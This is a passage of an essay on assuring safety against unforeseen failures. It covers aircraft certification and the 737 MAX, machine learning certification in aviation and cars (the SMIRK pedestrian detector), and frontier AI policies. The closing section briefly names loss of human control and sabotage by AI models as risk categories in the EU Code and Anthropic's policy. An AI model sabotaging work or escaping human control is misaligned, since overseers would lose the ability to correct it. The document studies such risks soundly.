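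All of this depends on failures being independent, and the FAA requires the manufacturer to show that they are. If the manufacturer can't, the FAA treats them as a single failure. Two computers running the same program don't protect against a mistake in that program, because both have it. A designer can instead use dissimilar channels, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task and the aircraft compares the results. This helps, but less than it would if the programs' failures were fully independent.

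Engineers look for shared causes of failure by examining which equipment sits close together, what fire, lightning or a burst tyre would damage, and which design or maintenance mistakes could affect several units. The FAA notes that these studies may reveal failures that nobody would otherwise foresee. The studies may also miss some failures. In one FAA example, an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal prevents the monitor from detecting the fault.

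Engineers may ignore a failure only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen, and they may not use a probability to argue this. The rule prevents a manufacturer from justifying a weak design with a low probability estimate, but it leaves the decision to expert opinion.

Pilots are often the last layer of containment. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of their errors. A safety analysis may assume that pilots will respond successfully if they can recognise the warning and the response is not too much work.

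### Continued airworthiness

Certification also sets up feedback from aircraft in service. Manufacturers turn some assumptions of the analysis into compulsory maintenance, for example by having mechanics check a backup often enough that it is unlikely to have failed unnoticed. When data on a new system are limited, they can start with extra precautions and relax them later, perhaps by checking less often once service data justify it. This is safer than adding precautions only after an accident.

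If a danger emerges in an aircraft already in service, the regulator estimates the risk and can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, change it or stop flying it. The FAA makes these estimates with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new, larger engines that affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS to make it feel like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

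*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing officials defended this design to a pilots' union. They said MCAS was not a single point of failure because the trained pilot was "part of the system". On that reasoning, a faulty sensor alone would not bring down the aircraft, because the pilots would stop the stabilizer from moving.

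Boeing had evidence that pilots might not contain an MCAS failure in time. FAA guidance indicated that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds, long enough for a catastrophe in a real flight. Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. It also didn't tell airline pilots that MCAS existed, even though it relied on them to contain a failure.

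Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving the 737 MAX unchanged. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the Transportation Department's Inspector General describes a December 2018 analysis that projected about 15 accidents over the fleet's service life. International Business Times dates the analysis to November and puts the service life at 45 years. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) reports a projection of one fatal crash every two or three years without FAA intervention.

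This was far above the certification objective. At $10^{-9}$ per hour, one failure condition would cause 15 crashes in 15 billion flight hours. Accumulating those hours in 45 years would take more than 100,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. It had taken interim measures, and on 27 November a Boeing official told the pilots' union that the changes might take about six weeks. At a constant rate of one crash every three years, the chance of a crash within six weeks is about 4%. That may look tolerable for a short time, but the software wasn't ready in six weeks.

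The estimate was also less reliable than it appeared. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the Inspector General found FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. The engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January 2019, and their report concluded that Boeing's information would not have allowed an independent reviewer to understand how MCAS worked. FAA managers were still reviewing that report when the second aircraft crashed.

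Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. At a rate of one crash every three years, the chance of another within 19 weeks of the Lion Air crash was about 11%, and probably less, because the fleet was still growing. The second crash makes it more likely that the FAA had underestimated the danger, but doesn't prove it. Shepardson reports that on 12 March an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the fleet's risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. The FAA grounded the MAX the next day.

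In a later review, the Inspector General found that the FAA had broadly followed its own risk assessment process after the crashes, according to HSToday. This makes the case more worrying, because following the process was not enough. The agency had not updated its guidance in over a decade and had no quantitative data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* adds that the FAA delayed the grounding after the second crash to obtain better data and had not overruled an internal recommendation.

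The FAA's feedback process thus had the same weakness as the certification. When the committee asked Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, whether the reliance on one sensor had raised serious concerns, he said it had not, because the design philosophy relied on pilots to intervene. A crash in which the pilots failed to recover the aircraft should have cast doubt on that assumption. The FAA could have treated it as false until someone tested it with ordinary crews without warning them.

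The FAA acted faster in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland. The agency says it grounded 171 aircraft within hours. It released them only after approving an inspection procedure. Grounding is expensive, but it protects passengers before anyone knows the cause or has estimated the risk.

The 2024 circular also changed certification guidance, following an instruction from Congress to emphasise the documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Under the circular, manufacturers should verify that pilots will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if they respond badly or not at all. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* says the National Academy of Sciences made 13 recommendations for improving TARAM after finding weaknesses that included too little training and expertise.

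### EASA's guidance for machine learning

Learned components don't fit development assurance well. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains the problem from the manufacturers' side. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercised doesn't help either. Almost every input activates the whole network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

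The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2024), addressed this in Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI. The paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them and may take decisions under their oversight (Level 2), but leaves more autonomous AI (Level 3) for later. These levels describe the AI's authority and are separate from assurance levels A to E. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance.

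For neural networks, learning assurance replaces much of the usual software process. Engineers define the conditions in which the component will operate, then collect and label data that represent those conditions. They train the network, test it on separate data, and estimate how well it will perform on inputs it has never seen. After training, they freeze the network and show that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

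For the pedestrian detector, such a process would prompt the team to ask whether its pictures covered different kinds of clothing. It would reveal the problem with reflective strips only if somebody included the strips in the description of the operating conditions or they happened to appear in the test data.

A research project that EASA commissioned and the European Union funded found that it is difficult in practice to judge whether a data set is complete and representative. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties. They tried assessment methods on aircraft damage inspection, collision avoidance for drones and the transcription of air traffic control speech. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors, and all needed careful expert analysis. The researchers still found the results encouraging because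 the methods helped to structure the assessment, but a structured expert judgement is much weaker than a measured bound on what the data lack.

EASA uses "explainability" to mean giving people understandable and relevant information about how an AI produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to find a fault, while pilots need something they can use during the flight. EASA also wants recordings for monitoring and investigations, which would help continued airworthiness. Once engineers know that a detector missed someone, an explanation can show them why. It is less useful for protection during flight, because a pilot with a few seconds to react may have no time to read it.

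The concept paper's safety risk mitigation block deals with whatever learning assurance and explainability don't cover. EASA named the residual risk of an AI "black box" as a challenge in the paper's first issue, in 2021. An applicant who can't gain enough insight into the model has to add other protection. A conventional monitor could check the network's output and hand over to a conventional backup, or a detector could reject unfamiliar inputs. These are ordinary aviation containment methods, and they address unlisted failures more directly than the other two blocks do, though the block's section takes up only two of the paper's 283 pages.

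The most effective protection may be the limit on where applicants can use machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only learned components that are trained offline on labelled examples and do not need assurance level A or B, the levels for components whose errors could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous condition. A component does not get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

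The limit reduces the required evidence to an amount that testing can provide. For a major failure condition at $10^{-5}$ per hour, the stopping rule requires about 300,000 hours without a failure, at 95% confidence. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would accumulate that in a year. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to accumulate the hours required for a catastrophic condition. The argument still depends on assigning the correct severity class, and the 737 MAX shows how badly that classification can go wrong when engineers count on a pilot to correct the machine.

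### Rules and standards since 2025

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, opened for three months of public comment in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). On its consultation page, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The specifications form a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase of the work running until 2027, with a third issue of the concept paper to come.

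Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for software. The committee began in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, the two standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, had listed a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

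In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA instead proposes to use existing certification rules wherever they work and to learn from small, low-stakes projects. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will start with learned AI. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the designers.

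One early project is a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It comes from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the Bezzecchi paper's three authors. Collins and the FAA placed the network at level D and agreed on what evidence would show that it complies with the rules. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can use to calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they like. A camera-based detector has no such reference, so this project is a limited guide to how regulators could approve one.

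The FAA also has doubts about the draft joint standard, which it thinks puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the component installed in the aircraft. It wants applicants to measure the trained model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the intended conditions. These measurements partly answer the objection that a full set of documents shows only that someone did the work. But the FAA also expects the data to cover the whole range of valid inputs, and Galibert and colleagues found no method that measures this coverage directly for images.

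## Whether the arguments hold for learned components

A learned component takes its behaviour from training data instead of a written specification, and this affects all four substitutes for a complete hazard list. European regulators can, at least for now, keep neural networks out of the aircraft functions where a failure would be most dangerous. Carmakers have less choice, because a pedestrian detector has to learn from examples and a pedestrian it misses may die.

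### What training changes

Testers of ordinary software can compare a program with its specification. The SMIRK team could specify how often its detector may miss a pedestrian, but not what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so example pictures show that instead. A test result is therefore a rate measured on a particular collection of pictures, and it holds for other pictures only as far as they resemble that collection.

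The failures also don't follow categories that people find natural. An engineer would think of darkness, rain and distance long before reflective strips on someone's limbs. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to find such conditions. Experts first list conditions they expect to make a laser-based detector miss objects, such as another object blocking the view. A statistical model then learns from road data how strongly each condition affects the misses. The experts examine the scenes the model rates as very improbable and look for a condition missing from their list, such as dense traffic. They add it and check whether fewer scenes remain unexplained.

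This method directs experts' attention well, but they still have to recognise the cause and obtain data labelled with it. It would help little if a detector failed on a texture nobody has a name for.

A little noise or a slightly different angle can also change a network's answer, even when a person would notice no difference. How much harm the errors do depends on their timing. *STEAM & MoSAFE* points out that a car can make up for one missed detection by braking harder afterwards, but a long run of misses may cause a crash. It adds that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to describe such runs. Networks that predict movement are even harder to test, because no single prediction is correct. A pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and a good prediction allows for both.

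A statistical bound can still be valid for a learned component, because testers who count injuries don't need to know whether rules or training produced the car's behaviour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds that its statistical methods are largely independent of the technology, but it warns about overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

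Learned components weaken the other substitutes for a complete list of failures more. Without a full specification, engineers following a careful process have less to check the network against. Containment depends on some sign that the network is wrong, and there is no such sign when the network overlooks a person. Field feedback leads to retraining, which can change the network's behaviour everywhere, including in situations it already handled well.

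### ISO/PAS 8800 and the missing threshold

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO already lists it for revision.

The document's introduction explains that ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, which is in effect a sufficiency argument. One clause covers how to structure and evaluate that argument, including how to use numerical targets alongside qualitative reasoning. Other clauses cover data, testing and monitoring in operation. Hazard analysis is out of scope, so any hazard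 that the vehicle's engineers overlooked will also be missing from the AI requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars.

The error rate allowed for a component can be far higher than the rate of harm allowed for the whole car. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, derives requirements for a module that judges whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The module may make at most one false classification in ten hours, which is one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. The paper's example of a risk target is one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. If only collisions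 counted, 999 of every 1,000 false classifications would have to end without one, and the developer would need evidence about drivers and traffic to show that they do.

The same requirement demands that 99% of classifications be correct. At five classifications a second, a 1% error rate would mean 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the two figures must count different things, perhaps single outputs and whole episodes. Qualcomm's engineers call the example a proof of concept and propose comparing the measured risk with the target, then tightening the requirements if the risk is too high. But an assessor who saw only the 99% figure would learn very little about collisions.

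### What AMLAS asks a developer to claim

The York method is more specific about the structure of the argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, designed it mainly for components that learn from labelled examples before use and don't keep learning afterwards. It has six stages, each with its own claim. Borg and colleagues supported these claims for SMIRK as follows:

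| Stage | Claim | Main support in SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in a defined environment | The five stages below |
| Requirements | The detailed requirements express the assigned ones correctly | Workshops and a formal inspection |
| Data | The data are sufficient | Scripted data generation, automatic checks and an inspection |
| Learning | The developers chose a suitable model and settings, and it passes their own tests | A development log and 139,526 test pictures |
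| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that had no influence on its development | 208,884 further pictures, tested by separate engineers |
| Deployment | The requirements still hold inside the whole system, which copes with the model's errors | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with random variations, and the safety cage |

AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as an input from the system's engineers. It also assumes that they assigned the right requirements to the learned component, and leaves the safety case for the whole system to show this. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter burden on the learned component if a part that doesn't use learning provides redundancy. They also want developers to account for any human who acts as a fallback, including that person's tendency to trust the machine too much.

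In the data claim, "sufficient" means relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Borg and colleagues took most of their data requirements from an earlier pedestrian-detection project, but removed the word "sufficient" to make them more specific. They required the data to include the complete range of environmental factors in SMIRK's operating conditions and all types of pedestrian.

The team could ask for completeness because it worked in a simulator. The simulator's catalogue contained eight suitable human figures: three men and three women in everyday or business clothes, a boy, and a male road worker. The team ran each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Nobody has such a catalogue for real roads, so the claim there would have to go back to "sufficient".

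### SMIRK's results

The operating conditions were about as easy as a developer could make them: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a speed limit of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, always upright. The network learned from only three figures, a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. The final verification used three different figures, a woman in business clothes, the boy and the road worker. It also used cubes and pyramids, for which the car should not brake.

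The safety cage includes a second network, an autoencoder trained on the same three figures. It compresses the part of the picture around a detected person to about a thirtieth of its original size and then reconstructs it. Its reconstructions are poor when the content is unlike the training data, so if the result differs from the original by more than a threshold, the cage treats the object as unfamiliar and the car doesn't brake. Detecting such unfamiliar input is called out-of-distribution detection.

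In the verification, the detector and cage gave these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

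Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement, but the last row shows that it did not. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, yet they checked the result against 3%. Although one of the two numbers may be a mistake, the detector meets the requirement as written on its own and fails it with its safety mechanism.

The detector also needs the cage, because without it the detector makes twice as many false detections as the limit allows. A false detection here can also be a badly placed box around a real person, in which case braking would be right. The cage rejected every cube and pyramid.

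The team then tested the whole system in simulated drives. The car braked as soon as it should have in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time. The car never braked for a geometric shape, and the system also passed the repeated runs with random variations. That makes 50 successful runs with a pedestrian. Even if these had been a random sample of real use, the stopping rule would show only that the car fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of encounters, at 95% confidence.

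### The road worker

The cage rejected 2,762 correct detections within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them showed the road worker. He is one of three figures that appear almost equally often in the verification data, so he should be in about a third of the pictures within that range. His miss rate is therefore between 8% and 9%, which is above the 7% limit even though the average of 3.2% is well below it.

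Borg and colleagues made a similar calculation for the boy because they considered children the most troublesome group, although the check was more necessary for the road worker. They found a miss rate of 0.81% for the boy within 50 metres.

His clothes are the likely reason, since nobody in the training data wore anything similar. But the hazard was already known. The team had listed road workers among the pedestrians SMIRK would meet, and the robustness requirements included identifying people whatever their appearance. The evidence was in the results, but it was split between two tables and obscured by an average.

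A wrong rejection is made more serious by another design decision: once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later pictures contain. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but if the object is a road worker, an error that would have delayed braking by a tenth of a second instead prevents it for the whole encounter. The road worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and the car braked every time, so the system tests alone would not have revealed the problem.

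Borg and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real car. The simulation contained almost nothing they hadn't put there, so the network encountered very few things other than pedestrians, and they don't know how to write good requirements for such examples. They gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and accept that more realistic ones might have changed the system results. The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also left out deliberate attacks, in which somebody designs a pattern to fool the network.

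They deserve much credit for publishing enough for outsiders to find the road worker. A manufacturer's confidential safety case with the same averages would probably have passed without comment.

### Does a test result carry over to new conditions?

SMIRK provides a small experiment on this question, because the team tested it on figures and shapes that were not in the network's training data. The detector's miss rate stayed low, at 0.28% in the developers' own test and 0.18% in the verification. The developers had chosen a setting that kept false detections below the 0.1% limit with some margin on data containing cylinders, but the rate rose to 0.42% when they tried spheres and cones. With the cage, the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.31% in the developers' test to 3.2% in the verification, although both used the same simulated roads.

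If only the mix of familiar conditions changes, a developer can correct for it. Suppose the share of road workers among pedestrians is $w$. The results above give them a miss rate of roughly 8.5% and everyone else about 0.5%, so the overall rate is

$M = 0.085\,w + 0.005\,(1 - w)$

If a third of pedestrians are road workers, as in the verification, this gives 3.2%. For the same network beside a construction site where nine in ten pedestrians are road workers, it gives 7.7%, which is above the limit.

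The correction requires a measured rate for every condition that matters, so it can't correct for a condition absent from the test. Simulation adds further uncertainty. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work in which some of them ran highly similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

Evidence from real roads supports the same conclusion. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces crashes on average but showed no benefit on unlit roads at night. A low error rate in a test can predict field performance fairly well only if the test samples the conditions of use and reports results for each separately.

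### Does a detector of unfamiliar input catch the dangerous cases?

An out-of-distribution detector measures whether a picture is unusual, not whether the network is wrong about it. The pedestrian detector was usually right about the road worker, but the cage overrode it.

The opposite case is worse. SMIRK sends a picture to the cage only after the pedestrian detector has reported a person. If the detector overlooks someone in reflective strips, the cage never examines the picture. It removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 metres in the verification, but it could not recover any of the 165 missed pedestrians within 50 metres. It added 2,762 misses of its own. (These totals say little about the balance on a road, where far fewer than 97% of the pictures would contain a pedestrian.)

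The team also faced a trade-off in choosing what the autoencoder should examine. At first it received the whole picture. This gave promising results for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the autoencoder could not pick out the geometric shapes because the background swamped them. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine several views.

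The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. A driverless taxi can't do that, but it could slow down for anything unfamiliar. This would protect a strangely dressed person but cause some unnecessary slowing.

Engineers can also check the network's output against written rules. SMIRK uses a simple check that rejects detections that defy common sense, such as a flying pedestrian. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a more formal monitor called FAME, which enforces explicit limits on what the AI component may do and moves the system to a safe state if the component breaks them. The developer can then argue that the monitor, whose rules can be verified, limits the harm even if the network fails without warning.

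A rule is a better foundation for a safety case than a second network's estimate of what is normal, but it covers only what people can express. It is easy to write a rule that an object on the radar must not vanish from one moment to the next. Engineers turned to a network because it is hard to write a rule that identifies a shape as a person.

### Do two networks make independent mistakes?

A developer might train two detectors separately and hope that one will detect people the other misses. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, from common cause failures, in which one underlying problem makes several systems fail almost together. Both are familiar from aviation, but two networks can also share gaps in their training data.

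Separate training does not make the failures independent, any more than separate programming teams did for ordinary software, and the effect can be calculated. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a newly trained network misses a particular pedestrian. It is small for most people and large for a few. If two networks come from separate training runs, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen pedestrian is the average of $\theta^2$, and

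$\text{average}(\theta^2) = (\text{average } \theta)^2 + \text{variance}(\theta)$

Full independence would give only the first term. The variance is there whenever some people are harder to detect than others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one pedestrian in 200 wears reflective strips, and that two networks each miss 90% of these people and 0.1% of everyone else, with misses independent within each group. Each network then misses 0.55% of pedestrians overall. If the misses were independent overall, both networks would miss the same person about once in 33,000 encounters. The actual rate in this example is about once in 250, because nearly all the joint misses involve people wearing strips. Adding the second network therefore removes only about a quarter of the first network's misses.

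In Kidd and Spivey's crosswalk tests of real cars, the Honda's and the Mazda's systems both failed on reflective strips. Combining those two would not have helped with the strips, but adding the Subaru's system would have. The tests did not establish how far each system relied on learning, though they suggest adding a channel that works differently rather than another of the same kind. Qualcomm's engineers ask for at least three kinds of sensor in their example (GPS, camera and radar).

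The effect of using two channels also depends on how they are connected. In SMIRK, the detector and the cage both have to agree before the car brakes. This reduces ghost braking, but a miss by either part stops the car from braking. If the car braked whenever either of two detectors reported a person, it would miss fewer people but ghost braking would increase. Neither arrangement reduces both hazards, though a majority vote among three channels could.

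### What survives retraining

The obvious repair for SMIRK is to add the road worker to the training data and retrain both networks. The hazards, requirements and test scenarios would still be valid, but the test results would not, because they came from the old networks. The team would also have to set the detection and rejection thresholds again.

It would also have a problem with test data, because AMLAS requires verification on data that had no influence on training. Once the road worker is in the training set, he can't be used to test the network on an unfamiliar pedestrian, and the catalogue contains only eight figures. A company with a fleet has far more data but faces the same temptation to train on pictures it needs for testing, because the pictures in which its network failed are the most useful for both.

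ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and Qualcomm's engineers report that a modified AI system needs a new approval before it returns to the road. This would be a change, because safety engineers have historically examined updates less closely than the first release, according to McDermid and colleagues. An update can introduce dangerous behavior, as when Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after an August 2025 update.

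Borg and colleagues suggest two topics for further research on SMIRK: safety cases that engineers update as the system changes, and the reuse of old evidence in new conditions. Some reuse is possible with simple arithmetic. If $p_{old}$ is the old network's miss rate, $b$ the share of cases that the new network newly gets wrong, and $f$ the share that it newly gets right, then

$p_{new} = p_{old} + b - f$

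Suppose a developer knows from a carefully labelled test that the old network misses 3.2% of pedestrians. The developer runs the old and new networks on 100,000 new pictures, each showing a pedestrian reported by the radar. The networks disagree on 1,300. Reviewers examine only those 1,300 and find that the new network is wrong in 400 and right in 900, so its miss rate is 3.2% + 0.4% − 0.9% = 2.7%.

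This carries over the old estimate, provided that the old network would still miss 3.2% in the new pictures. The developer should also check who is in the 400. If most of them are children, the lower average hides a new danger. If the tolerable rate is very small, the stopping rule applies again. After 100,000 cases without a new error, the developer can say only that new errors occur in fewer than about 3 cases in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

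Replaying old test drives through the new network gives more direct evidence, as long as the drives weren't in its training data. But a replay can't show what happens after the new version makes a different decision. If it brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened.

### A battery gauge and a pedestrian detector

The arguments work best when the task is narrow, the operating conditions are limited, and a conventional method can take over. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The component uses no complex sensors, so the paper treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient without ISO 21448. Nobody can read a specification out of the network, but this hardly matters because engineers can measure the true charge in a laboratory, test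 the component across the temperatures and loads a battery encounters, and have the system fall back on a cautious conventional estimate if the component's answer looks implausible.

SMIRK can be defended in a similar way. It operates on a simple road, and the driver can brake if the network doesn't. With a good fallback, a fairly high error rate in the network is acceptable, and ordinary testing can measure a rate that high. Supporters can fairly add that the alternative is usually no pedestrian braking at all. A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians still greatly benefits the other 97%, provided it seldom brakes unnecessarily.

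The case against is that these limits often depend on the abilities in doubt. The car has to know that it is still inside its operating conditions, and in Qualcomm's example a learned module makes that judgement. If it mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it, the car offers hands-off driving where it shouldn't. The human fallback weakens as the system improves, because a driver who has seen it work a thousand times will watch less closely. In a driverless taxi there is no such fallback. SMIRK is also a warning about narrow conditions. With eight figures, one road and permanent sunshine, its safety case still overlooked a group of people that its authors had listed. (For language models in cars, which have no narrow task, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.)

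The safety argument therefore depends heavily on whether the fallback works even when nobody notices the network's error. A slow shuttle could brake for every object its radar detects, whether person or cone, because a needless stop from 20 km/h rarely hurts anyone. Its safety case would then barely depend on the pedestrian detector. At 70 km/h a needless emergency stop can kill, so the car has to distinguish people from cones, and the developer has to show that the network can do this for people who were not in its training data.

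## Rules and company policies on unlisted risks of frontier models

The SMIRK team could be sure that its two hazards covered the car's braking decision. Nobody can be sure that a list of hazards is complete for a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. People use the same model to write software, plan biology experiments and prepare government papers, and each use has its own dangers. Lawmakers and AI companies therefore name a few dangers they consider the worst, but they differ in how they treat the rest.

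### The EU Code: four named risks and a duty to look for more

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

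That chapter specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory must also look for other ways the model might seriously harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, using evidence that includes incidents and near misses. The signatory then decides which of these risks are systemic.

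The company sets an acceptance criterion for each risk it has identified. For the four specified risks, the criterion must include measurable tiers of capability. The company applies the criterion with a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. In the formula $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n + u$, the margin makes the estimate of each $r$ more cautious but does not account for $u$. The company must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. It could allow for $u$ in that judgment, but the Code gives no method for doing so.

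After release, signatories monitor the model. They must update the report that justified its release if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models. They must also report serious incidents. The first incident report is due within two days of learning that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines depend only on the harm, so they also apply when the cause is a failure that nobody had listed.

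The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act let the European Commission fine these companies only from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. As of late 2026, the Commission has had this power for about four months, which is too short to show how strictly it will interpret the duty to search for other risks.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

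Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once made a much stronger claim about unlisted risks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". It also promised to map the most likely and consequential threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause harm with an AI model, and how.

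Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) went further and promised to make "a compelling case" that no threat model outside the company's evaluations carried a substantial amount of risk. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025), a critique in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the passage and makes this point. The promise is a sufficiency claim about $u$, and few developers of cars or aircraft make one so directly.

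Collman and colleagues found a counterexample in the same policy. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI models might be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Anthropic's limited understanding of persuasion is a reason to investigate the risk, but it does not show that the risk is small.

They also argue that a compelling case would have to cover all the unevaluated threat models together. This is a stricter test than showing that each one poses little risk. Suppose a company leaves out 50 independent threat models, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each risk may look insubstantial on its own, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 5%. The heavy tail Koopman describes poses the same problem for cars.

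### Version 3 and the narrower claim

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on every developer, and argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

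Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list of risks, along with all references to cyber operations, which the old policy had placed under "active assessment". It added sabotage by AI models. The new policy gives no reason for the removals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider those risks unlikely to become catastrophic, which would be a reasonable ground for removing them if Anthropic had published its analysis.

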